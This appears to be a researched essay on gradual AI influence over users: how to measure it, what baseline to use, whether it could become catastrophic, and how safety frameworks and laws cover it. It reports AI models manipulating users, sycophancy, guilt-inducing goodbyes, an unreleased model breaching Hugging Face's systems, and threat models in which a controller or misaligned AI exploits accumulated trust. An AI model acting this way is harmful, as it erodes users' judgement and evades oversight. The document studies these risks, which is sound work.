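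A recommender may show the same kinds of items to learn someone's tastes. One way to distinguish learning from tampering is to check whether the system still had anything to learn. In the worked example, a user clicks items she favours 40% of the time and others 10% of the time. If the system started with even odds that she favoured a certain kind of item, five unclicked items of that kind in a row would raise the probability that she did not to about 88%. Showing a few more might still be a reasonable check, but showing them for weeks would need another explanation.

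The test requires records of the system's estimates from the early phase, which may be long over when an investigation begins. Some influence has no such phase. Flattery, for example, can win a good rating with the first message, so a system that relies on it never has to give anything up.

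## How can gradual influence be measured, and against what baseline?

The most direct way to measure influence is to ask people what they think, let them talk to a system, and ask them again. Google DeepMind did this for *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 on a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements. About a third then discussed it with a model that had hidden instructions to push them towards one side and use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and was told not to deceive them. The rest read flip cards that favoured one side. The conversations lasted at least five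 exchanges. Afterwards, participants rated their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or staking part of a bonus payment.

The table shows how many people changed sides, among those who began on the side that the model or the cards argued against.

| Topic | Flip cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
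| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Food supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the investment studies, about 61% of people who had talked to a model also staked some of their bonus on their new opinions, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards.

In the public policy studies, the model told to manipulate used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other model, but it did not change significantly more minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion. Counting manipulative tactics would therefore be a poor way for an auditor to measure how much a system influences people.

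The flip cards were also one-sided, so these results measure what a conversation adds to slanted text, and the model's total effect could be larger. The choice of comparison may also partly explain the weak result for supplements, because those cards took the form of focus-group reviews and people found them unusually convincing. In DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

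Gradual influence poses a further problem, because the participants gave their final opinions straight after the conversation. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes the same weakness in two of its experiments. Sharing feelings with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human next time, but they made that choice immediately afterwards. The researchers therefore added a month-long study to find out whether the preference lasts. A system could also change people so little in each conversation that no single-session test would detect it.

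### How many people, and for how long?

Suppose a chatbot shifts some attitude by 0.02 standard deviations a week. A study comparing two equal groups needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the 5% significance level. (The 16 is rounded from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)².) If the drift is linear and nobody drops out, the required group size falls with the square of the number of weeks.

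| Length of study | Accumulated drift | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.02 | 40,000 |
| 3 weeks | 0.06 | about 4,400 |
| 7 weeks | 0.14 | about 820 |
| 26 weeks | 0.52 | 59 |

Doubling the length of the study cuts the number of people needed by three-quarters. The chatbot trials of three or four weeks had hundreds of people per group rather than thousands, so they would probably have missed a drift of this size. The experiment on X's feed lasted about seven weeks, which would have made the drift much easier to detect. By contrast, the manipulative model's effect on investment choices was equivalent to roughly 0.7 standard deviations, which a study could detect with about 35 people per group after one conversation.

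Real drift may not be linear. If a tenth of the accumulated change faded each week, the total after 26 weeks would be about 0.19 instead of 0.52, and the study would need around 460 people per group. People also drop out. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 89% of participants completed four weeks. At that rate, fewer than half would remain after 26 weeks, so the study would need to recruit nearly 1,000 people per group. That is still far more practical than recruiting 40,000 for a week. People who dislike what a chatbot is doing to them may also be the first to leave, which is a more serious problem than the larger sample.

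Drift that is easy to detect in a group can be undetectable in one person. Suppose that two measurements of people who haven't changed, taken half a year apart, have a correlation of 0.8. About one in five of these people would appear to have risen by 0.52 standard deviations or more by chance. A user who retook a questionnaire therefore couldn't tell from her scores whether her chatbot had changed her. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses a similar problem for systems that learn from people's moral judgements: a person's answers may shift because her views have developed or because she answers inconsistently.

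The study also needs the right comparison group. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 992 people who asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another had a profile of the user from a survey, and a third had neither. Feelings of closeness to the chatbot rose by about 0.15 points a session, from an average of around 4 points, with similar rises for all three versions. People also came to see the chatbot as more competent and became more willing to take its advice.

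This is good evidence that personalization did not cause the growing closeness. But every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't separate the effect of the conversations from the effects of getting used to the task or answering the same questions every day. Akbulut and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations between versions, with a target of 380 people for each. A difference that grew by 0.02 standard deviations a week would take 15 weeks to become that large.

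### Long holdouts and early predictors

Technology companies have the same problem when they test their products. *Evaluating for the long term* is based on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. A typical experiment at these companies lasts between three days and three months, but the business results they care about most take longer to appear.

A long holdout is the clearest way to measure gradual influence. Facebook removed some quality rules, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. In another Facebook experiment, users who received only the most relevant notifications spent less time on the platform at first, but more after a year. In both cases, a decision based on the first few weeks would have gotten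 the direction of the long-term effect wrong.

The experts thought such reversals were rare, and that published research exaggerates them because they make interesting stories. Effects more often change in size, as in the tests at Pandora and YouTube. Google found that users were still adjusting many weeks after a change in the number of mobile adverts. When a social media feed changes, the effect on daily use takes around a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect follows a smooth exponential curve, a one-week test captures only about 15% of the final effect, and a three-month test about 88%. Effects can also shrink. A Pinterest experiment with badges raised daily use by 7% soon after it began but by only 2.5% in the long run.

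Because long experiments are expensive, companies usually predict the long-run effect from an early measurement, called a surrogate. The simplest surrogate is an early version of the outcome itself, such as visits in the first week as a predictor of visits after six months. Netflix looked back at 200 experiments and found that the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. This supports using surrogates for that kind of business decision, but two months is short compared with the years people spend on these services.

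Predicting user state is harder. A researcher might hope to use how often users mention their friends in the first week to predict how lonely they will be after a year. To check whether this works, she would need long experiments that measured both, but companies' long experiments mainly measure use and revenue.

A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-term outcome once a company tries to raise it. One expert at the workshop described a platform where people who are active on day 7 also tend to be active on day 60. If the company starts sending a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise, but activity on day 60 may not.

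Holdouts also have limits. A company may update its chatbot many times in a year, so a year-long holdout would measure the combined effect of all those versions. This can show what the product has done to people, but it doesn't help the company decide which version to withdraw.

### Following the same person over time

Companies and researchers could also learn more from the conversations themselves. *Long-term Measurements* gives the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. Ten mentions in one conversation might reflect curiosity about the subject, but one a week for ten weeks could be a sign of growing risk, even though the amount of text is similar. Language models are poor at keeping track of elapsed time, and a filter that checks each conversation separately would miss the pattern.

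The paper recommends combining records of conversations with established questionnaires about loneliness, dependence, values and confidence in one's own abilities, among other things. Controlled trials can do this, but they rarely last more than a few weeks. Records of ordinary use cover longer periods, but they can't prove what caused a change, and companies own most of them. Researchers can expose simulated users to harmful systems without hurting anyone, but simulations tend to become unrealistic over long periods.

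DeepMind's studies show the last problem even over short periods. In simulated conversations about public policy, the model that had a hidden goal but wasn't told to manipulate used manipulative tactics in 22.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% in conversations with real people.

Software could replace weekly questionnaires by estimating a user's state from what she writes, but a lonely user might never mention loneliness. Automated judgements are also least reliable in unclear cases, which probably make up most of gradual influence. When the DeepMind researchers used a language model to identify manipulative tactics, it was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult ones.

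Another proposal is to look for inflection points, where a change starts to speed up, as some clinical researchers do when studying mental disorders. This could work well for a user whose delusions are escalating, but it would not detect a steady drift of 0.02 standard deviations a week, because such a drift never speeds up.

*Long-term Measurements* also suggests using these measures in training, as rewards or as limits on what a system may do. That would address the short-sightedness of training on immediate approval. But if the reward were a loneliness score estimated from text, the system could learn to steer users away from talking about loneliness. Developers would therefore need to keep at least one measure out of training.

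These proposals require storing months of private conversations. Users could donate their chats, or software could add random noise to the data before it leaves their devices. The noise would protect privacy but make a small drift harder to detect. Asking people questions can also affect their preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that people often form a preference only when asked about it. Researchers could check for this by questioning some participants every week and others only at the end.

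### Penalizing changes in preferences

Even a perfect measurement of how much a person had changed would not show whether the change was harmful. A good teacher also changes what pupils enjoy, and a good therapist changes what a patient fears.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try to avoid having to define harmful preference changes. They name a few changes that they consider fairly safe and treat large departures from those as suspect. They use two reference points: the preferences a user had at the start, and those she would have developed if the recommender had shown her items at random.

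Their method trains a neural network on records of what users saw and chose, so that it can estimate each user's preferences and predict how they will develop. The researchers can then simulate how a new recommender would change the same users' preferences before any real person encounters it.

In the model, a user's preferences at time t are a list of numbers, u(t), and the item she chooses is another list, x(t). Her engagement is the product u(t)·x(t), which is high when the item suits her. An ordinary recommender that optimizes for the long term maximizes the sum of this product over time. The penalized version instead maximizes the sum of

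u(t)·x(t) + u(0)·x(t) + r(t)·x(t),

where u(0) is her initial preferences and r(t) is the preferences she would have had with random recommendations. To score well, an item has to suit the person she has become, the person she was, and the person she might have been without a recommender choosing for her.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences | Total |
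|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement by pushing users towards one narrow set of preferences. By the users' original standards, what they now chose had slightly negative value. The penalty kept their preferences much closer to both reference points but reduced engagement by about 30%. Few companies would accept that loss voluntarily, though the paper describes it as slight.

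The penalized system's high total is unsurprising because the researchers trained the system to maximize it. A better test makes the method learn users' preferences from their choices, as it would in practice. In that test, the penalized system still did far better, scoring 15.52 compared with 3.36 for an unpenalized one trained in the same way. However, the learned model overestimated the total for the ordinary long-term recommender in the table, at 8.91 instead of the true 6.33. An auditor using this model would have ranked the two systems correctly but underestimated how far the ordinary one had moved people.

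All of these users were simulated, because nobody can directly observe a real person's preferences to check the estimates. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation to reward manipulation, by making users with certain preferences more predictable. They acknowledge that real preferences are more complicated and that the method depends on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. The experiment shows that a penalty can work if the model of users is roughly right, but not that anyone has such a model for a real platform.

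### Which version of a person should a system serve?

In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Months later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant has spent that time soothing her worries about her health, she may now be content, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

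The paper compares eight rules for deciding whose preferences count in such cases, including a person's current, initial and final preferences. Every rule either permits influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the system can do very little. The paper's examples are tiny, so they prove that each rule can fail but not how often it would. More broadly, the paper observes that the numbers in its story of a system turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist would also fit a story in which the influence seems welcome. A formula that uses only the strength of a person's preferences before and after the influence therefore cannot always distinguish education from manipulation.

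Measuring gradual influence requires choosing a baseline, because the size of the effect depends on it. Suppose a woman's interest in politics rises from 50 to 70 on a 100-point scale during a year with a news app. Over the same year, interest among similar people without the app rises from 50 to 65 because of an election, while interest among similar people with a random feed falls from 50 to 40. The app has raised her interest by 20 points compared with her earlier self, by 5 compared with no app, and by 30 compared with a random feed. If she is glad to have become interested, she may see no reason to investigate the app's influence.

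The most natural baseline for measuring cause and effect is **no system**, but that can mean many things. Without a companion app, someone might call a friend, watch television or download a rival app, and the measured effect would be different in each case. If nearly everyone uses a product, even people who avoid it live among others whom it has influenced. Life without the system is also not always a good standard. Suppose a therapy chatbot keeps a person stable when her depression would otherwise have worsened. It has changed her course considerably, and a rule that required her to develop as she would have without it would forbid that help.

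A **random feed** is a more practical baseline because a platform can create it without removing the product. But random items influence people too. In the 2022 simulation, users with random recommendations drifted in the opposite direction from those with the ordinary recommenders. The direction of drift can depend on what is in the catalogue. If most of a site's videos are about celebrities, most of a random feed will be too. It isn't clear what the equivalent would be for a chatbot, since a random reply would be useless.

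Using a person's earlier values as the baseline respects what she wanted before the system could change it, but it also counts all learning as deviation. In one of the 2024 paper's examples, Charlie starts using a therapy chatbot while he still approves of his unhealthy habits of thought. A chatbot that served his initial preferences would encourage those habits, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

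Serving a person's earlier values can even make them miserable. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant faithful to his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Earlier values are also hard to measure in practice when people have used a service for years, because the earliest values a researcher can record may already be partly the result of using it.

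**Later endorsement.** Asking people afterwards whether they endorse how they changed allows for growth, but a system can influence their answer too. Bob the conspiracy theorist would approve of what the system did to him, so this baseline is least reliable when the influence has been most successful.

Combining baselines helps but doesn't remove the difficulty. The strictest of the eight rules allows a system to act only if every version of a person it could bring about would be at least as happy with the result as with no system. This protects Bob, because his original self objects to the conspiracy theories. But it gives every possible self a veto, and in Bob's case only a system that does nothing passes. A language course could also fail if one possible version of the student came to resent the hours she spent on it.

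Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences, measured against a reference point that depends on the setting. For an educational chatbot, the reference might be a human tutor, which allows for teaching without treating every change as harmless. The approach works less well where the human equivalent may itself be manipulative, such as a pushy salesperson. Somebody would also have to choose the reference.

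None of the four baselines uses evidence about what kind of change a person wanted when she signed up. People take a Spanish course to change, but few open a news app hoping to become angrier. Carroll and colleagues note that their 2024 model cannot directly represent such wishes, and suggest that adding them might be useful. These wishes could not be the only test, because people can't foresee every change they would welcome. But many users of companion apps say they want to feel less lonely, and a company could ask them about it after six months and compare their answers with those of a holdout group.

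## Could influence without a cash-out moment be catastrophic, and do safety rules cover it?

Most of the effects researchers have measured in users are small, while a catastrophe is large by definition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes existential risk, a stricter idea, as covering consequences severe enough to threaten humanity's survival or future potential.

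Slow harm can add up to OpenAI's threshold. Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems account for 48 minutes of phone use a day. If 200 million people lost that much time and valued it at $5 an hour, the loss would be about $290 billion a year. This figure is crude, because people enjoy some of that time and the estimate comes from at most a few thousand volunteers. But even if it were right, few people would call the loss a catastrophe, because everyone could recover by using their phones less the next year. To be catastrophic, slow harm would have to be very hard to reverse or leave a society unable to withstand another shock.

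### Small harms that weaken a society

*Two types of AI existential risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes one way this could happen. A decisive risk ends in one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk grows out of many lesser harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, which weaken institutions and make each other worse. Most of the damage is done by the time a shock that a healthy society would have survived brings about a collapse.

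A toy model shows why slow weakening could matter so much. Suppose the size of each year's worst shock follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and a society collapses only if the shock exceeds its resilience. With a resilience of 7, the chance of collapse is e⁻⁷, or about 1 in 1,100 a year. If resilience falls by 2% a year, a decline that wouldn't look alarming in any single year, it will be about 3.8 after 30 years, and the chance of collapse will be about 1 in 45 a year.

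These numbers are invented, and the result depends on nobody repairing the damage. If schools, courts and newspapers restored resilience as fast as it fell, the risk would stay at 1 in 1,100. So the argument needs a reason to think that the damage happens faster than it can be repaired.

Li and colleagues suggest that people tend not to notice harms that depend on a history of AI use. They call the underestimation of these harms "trajectory neglect" and attribute it to safety work's focus on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. In their example, someone repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, but over many sessions the assistant keeps confirming the same story and learns which explanations the user accepts.

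They argue that such harm is hard to see because it leaves no single record to inspect, may have other causes, and can't be measured without choosing an outcome, a period and a baseline.

Chatbots may tie their influence on someone more closely to what they learn about her than social media feeds do. A feed mostly selects from existing posts, but a chatbot can write a new answer to her latest objection, remember that objection next week, and use what she said about her marriage when she asks about her job. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and say that social media research doesn't prove that chatbots have the same effects.

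Some steps of this route have more evidence than others. Experiments support the first step, that repeated use can change people. X's algorithm shifted some opinions, and three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot slightly lowered users' satisfaction with other people. The second step is that these changes in individuals weaken institutions. Li and colleagues suggest, for instance, that offices relying on similar AI recommendations could repeat the same bias across many cases. That is plausible, but none of the trials measured whether heavy chatbot use across a town makes its schools or elections run worse. The last step, that weak institutions lead to collapse, rests on argument and historical analogy.

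### Losing control without being deceived

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a route to catastrophe that requires no deception. It argues that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers. If AI systems do more of the work people do now, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. People's loss of influence in one area could then spread to others, for example if companies that no longer need many workers use their wealth to shape the law.

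Oil states are a rough test of the first step. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes are often less accountable to their citizens, although political scientists disagree about how much of this oil causes. AI could go much further, by making governments less dependent on their citizens for mental work as well as taxes. No country has yet gone through that change, so the later steps remain a forecast.

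People who were losing economic power could still vote, protest and organize. Continuing influence could weaken their wish to do so, or their confidence in their own judgement. Sharma and colleagues found users who repeatedly asked Claude for moral verdicts and for scripts to follow in their private lives. However, such conversations were a small minority, and asking a chatbot how to answer a boyfriend is weak evidence that someone would give up on politics.

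Loyal AI advisers might prevent this if most people had them, since an adviser could warn a citizen that she was losing influence and help her do something about it. But an adviser whose maker rewards it for return visits has no particular incentive to give that warning, and some incentive not to encourage her to rely on other people. Competition could also push companies and governments to hand decisions to AI, even if everyone would prefer to slow down, because those that do may outperform those that keep people in charge.

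### Influence that somebody else spends

In a third route, one party builds the influence and another later cashes it out. Barnes (2021) gave an early description of the conditions for this in *Risks from AI persuasion*. She imagined a companion bot tailored to one person, who would have a roughly even chance of having formed an emotional bond with it after some months. The bot would then influence that person's opinions much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would, except that someone else could fully control the opinions it expressed. Barnes also described an assistant so reliable on everyday matters that its user let it filter their news.

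Barnes gave each of these a 30% chance of being technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, but called the numbers "very made-up". Her description of how such influence could last is more useful. A system doesn't have to persuade people permanently if they trust it above other sources and return before the effect wears off. In the earlier example of a drift that fades by a tenth each week, the total would level off at about 0.2 standard deviations and stay there as long as the person kept talking to the system.

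This route can end in disaster only if many people come to rely on a system, control of it changes, and whoever gains control can turn that reliance into action.

The first condition is partly met. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (Yang, 2026) reports that mobile AI apps in China had 722 million monthly users by the end of 2025. Most of these people probably use AI for ordinary tasks, but Akbulut and colleagues found that people became more willing to take a chatbot's advice over just five days.

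Control can also change quickly. The sycophantic GPT-4o update reached millions of people within two days. OpenAI soon reversed it, but a new owner who intended the harm would have no reason to reverse such an update.

Evidence for the third condition is limited to small acts. Some volunteers in Gressel and colleagues' scam study installed a harmless app at an AI agent's request, and many people in DeepMind's experiments changed their minds about an investment after one conversation. Neither result shows how many people would break the law, hand over a password at work or support a coup because a trusted chatbot urged them to.

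Using the influence on everyone would also expose it. If each user again had a one-in-a-million chance each day of proving the manipulation in public, a controller who used it on 100 million people could expect about 100 exposures on the first day. With only 50 targets, such as officials or engineers, the chance of any exposure that day would be about 0.005%. Mass manipulation is therefore most dangerous when a single day is enough, as in an election or a bank run, while selective manipulation could continue for much longer.

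A misaligned AI system could inherit the same influence. Unlike the system in Bostrom's treacherous turn, it would not have to earn trust first, because a product team would already have earned it, perhaps with an earlier, harmless model. No published case appears to show this whole sequence, whether a human or an AI takes over.

### Why it might never become a catastrophe

Sceptics can point out, for instance, that a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot had no detectable effect on emotional health. Barnes herself notes that only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017, and that the propaganda effects she found in a review of the research were small, such as one or two percentage points of vote share. She also argues that evolution would have selected against people who were easy for strangers to manipulate, so there shouldn't be many simple tricks that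 work on nearly everyone.

People can also stop using a product, and most of those who answered the follow-up to the Replika trial had not gone back to the app. People hear from many sources, whose influences may cancel out. If ten equally popular products each shifted their own users' opinions by 0.12 standard deviations in a random direction, the average shift across the population would typically be about 0.04.

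Even a large harm may not bring down a civilization. Tobacco kills millions of people a year, yet the countries where they lived still have working governments and elections. Companion apps could likewise cause a great deal of loneliness without being catastrophic in the way a nuclear war could be.

The usual reply to the first point is that past campaigns had too little time with each person. Barnes thinks friends and partners influence people far more than campaigns do because they spend much more time with them, and that AI removes this limit on time. This is a good reason not to extrapolate from television adverts, but it doesn't show that AI companions will have as much influence as a spouse. The trials so far have been too short to tell.

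The argument about leaving is weaker for the people who matter most here, those who chose a companion and have relied on it for years. If they do leave, it may be for a rival with the same incentive. Products' effects can cancel out when they push opinions in different directions, but every product that earns from return visits gains from more reliance on AI. If all ten products pushed their users towards more reliance by 0.12 standard deviations, the average shift would be the full 0.12.

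The comparison with tobacco is the hardest to answer. Unlike smoking, an AI adviser could affect how people judge the evidence about it. Barnes worries that persuasive AI could help ideologies hold on to their followers, who would then keep their children away from rival systems for fear of manipulation. In an extreme case, this could produce isolated groups that cannot cooperate, or an authoritarian government that lasts indefinitely. Such a society would have trouble correcting its mistakes, so this outcome could meet the stricter definition of catastrophe. But the mechanism is speculative, and Barnes estimated the threat at perhaps a tenth of that from more standard alignment failures.

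Societies have corrected some of the harm so far, but slowly. The 2026 court rulings against Meta came more than two decades after Facebook began. The rulings are evidence that people can respond to gradual harm, but a 20-year delay would be dangerous if the technology changed much faster than social media did.

Of the three routes, the one in which another party later uses the influence has the best evidence for its individual steps. Researchers have observed growing trust, sudden changes in a system's behaviour and compliance with small requests. The other two routes depend more on untested claims about whole institutions.

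### When a model can manipulate

Companies and governments already have rules that mention manipulation, but different things trigger them. Google's rule depends on what a model can do. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a harmful manipulation level in September 2025, and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps it. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, to an extent that would reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

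The definition refers to change "over the course of interactions", so it doesn't require a single decisive act. But Google's rules otherwise fit continuing influence poorly. Google classes manipulation as misuse, which it defines as harm by "threat actors" who use a model's capabilities. A company that trains its own companion app to bring people back would not normally count as a threat actor. For weapons and misalignment, Google also tracks a lower level of capability, at which a model could cause significant but not severe harm. It has not set such a level for manipulation.

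A capability test also measures the model, whereas the incentive to hold someone's attention usually comes from the product. The same model, with the same capabilities, could answer tax questions in one app and play a jealous girlfriend in another, but only the second developer might reward it for making users feel guilty about leaving.

When Google decides whether a release is acceptable, its framework allows it to consider whether other public models have similar capabilities and weaker protections, since its own release would then add little risk. This is reasonable for instructions that anyone can already find, but less so for harm that accumulates across many products, because every company could correctly call its own contribution small while the total kept growing.

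Google also cites the "lower velocity" of harm from manipulation and the possibility of social defences as reasons not to impose very costly security on a model at this level. Slower harm gives people more time to respond, but the extra time helps only if someone is measuring the harm. The framework's level concerns the model's capability rather than what has happened to users after several years.

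### When the harm must be sudden or severe

OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible without advanced AI, and "instantaneous or irremediable". To meet the last criterion, the harm must be felt immediately or be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion. The 2025 version doesn't, because OpenAI concluded that persuasion risks don't fit its criteria and that many of them need solutions across society. OpenAI doesn't say which criterion they fail. Slow influence might not meet the fifth, which requires harm to be either felt immediately or irreversible. Its harm isn't felt immediately. It could still qualify as irreversible, but that would be very hard to prove before the harm had occurred, when the rule could still help prevent it.

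The AI commentator Mowshowitz criticized the decision in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objecting that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a "Research Category", the company's label for possible severe risks it is still studying. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would still deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (the rules for how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. A revised Model Spec from autumn 2026 bears directly on continuing influence. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI criticizes models that optimize for "immediate approval" and asks its models to consider what a user might think after more reflection,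 without deciding for her what she really wants. These are sensible aims for a chatbot's replies, but they don't specify which engagement figures the company may use to choose between versions of a model.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after one of the company's unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced changes to monitoring, alignment and security in response to this identifiable incident, but none that concern persuasion.

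Legal requirements have brought manipulation back in a separate document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets European and Californian rules, covers harmful manipulation along with cybersecurity, weapons and loss of control. But Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework defines systemic risk as more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act also bases its threshold for catastrophic risk on a single incident. If the report is right, manipulation whose harm is spread over millions of users and several years could fall below the threshold, however large the total.

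The European Union's code of practice is broader. It describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, and gives particular weight to influence that spans several turns of conversation and that people can't reasonably detect. But the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page says the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Many companion apps run on smaller models or on models made by others, so their developers have no duties under that chapter.

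### When harm builds up

Article 5 of the EU AI Act applies to AI systems of any size and bans, among other things, subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. This test fits a scam better than a companion app, because a lawyer would have to identify the decision. If someone opens an app every evening for three years, each use might count as a separate decision, or none might count.

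Another ban in the same article has no such requirement. It covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if the systems materially distort behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says that this harm may accumulate over time. It also says that a provider need not intend the harm, which matters for systems that learn to manipulate through training.

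These provisions are the closest European law comes to covering continuing influence, but they have gaps. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but don't create duties. Under Recital 29, common and lawful commercial practices, for example in advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation, and a company could argue that daily rewards are one such practice. Loneliness by itself might not count as a specific social situation. A regulator would also need to show that the system distorted someone's behaviour, which requires choosing a baseline.

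China's rules on companion services, introduced in July 2026, require less proof, because a regulator can check compliance without proving that the service harmed anyone. The rules apply to services that offer "sustained emotional interaction". As Yang describes them, a provider must alert users who show signs of excessive dependence and send a reminder after more than two hours of continuous use. When a user asks to stop, the service must stop at once and may not try to keep her talking.

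The ban on obstructing exit is the most precise of the three, because it would prohibit many of the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. The two-hour reminder would miss a great deal, since five to ten minutes a day were enough for relationship-seeking chatbots to increase attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial. The dependence alert tells users that the content comes from an AI, which the participants in that trial already knew. It may help people who have become confused about this, but someone can know that her companion is a machine and still be unable to give it up.

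The rules also exclude work assistants, education and customer service. That keeps the burden on ordinary software low, but people can come to rely on a work assistant's judgement without feeling affection for it.

Companies responded more drastically than these duties seem to require. Yang, writing in state media, reports that the Chinese platforms Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao suspended customizable agents, including virtual romantic partners and recreations of people who had died. This removed the products that probably had the strongest hold on some users, but ended those relationships abruptly. Nobody appears to have published evidence on how the users fared.

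Li and colleagues propose that the evidence a company must provide should depend on the role it offers its product for. A company that sells a persistent personal adviser would have to provide evidence about sustained use, including whom it studied and for how long, while a tool for one isolated task would need much less. Users could report a harmful pattern without pointing to one offending sentence. The rule addresses the right problem, but it carries the same privacy risks as other long-term measurement, so they recommend consent, limited storage and secure access. They leave open how much evidence is enough.

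### Two threat models

Rules written for one kind of threat can miss the other at almost every point, as a side-by-side threat model makes clear.

| | Single extraction | Continuing influence |
|---|---|---|
| Asset at risk | Money, passwords, or control of a system | The user's habits, judgement and relationships, and possibly a society's ability to correct its mistakes |
| Source of payoff | One act, or a short run of acts, that uses up trust | Each further day of attention, approval or reliance |
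| Timing of harm | Sudden, after a period of good behaviour | Gradual, with no clear first or last day |
| Evidence | A costly request, a transfer, a change in behaviour, or a written plan | The training reward, the rules for choosing releases, long holdouts, and how the system treats people who are vulnerable or trying to leave |
| Response | Block or delay the act, restrict access, and recover what was lost | Change the reward, study long-term use, make leaving easy, and keep some measures of users' lives out of training |

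Influence that another party uses later moves from the right-hand column to the left-hand one, so the best time to intervene may be when control changes. Many countries already require a regulator's approval before anyone buys a large stake in a bank, because depositors would have little time to react to a dishonest owner. A similar check could apply to the sale of a companion app with millions of regular users, or to a major change in what its developers reward. This check would not protect against an intruder, or an AI system whose goals differed from its stated reward all along. Those cases still require the security measures and tests for betrayal in the left-hand column, even if the product has so far only taken up its users' time.
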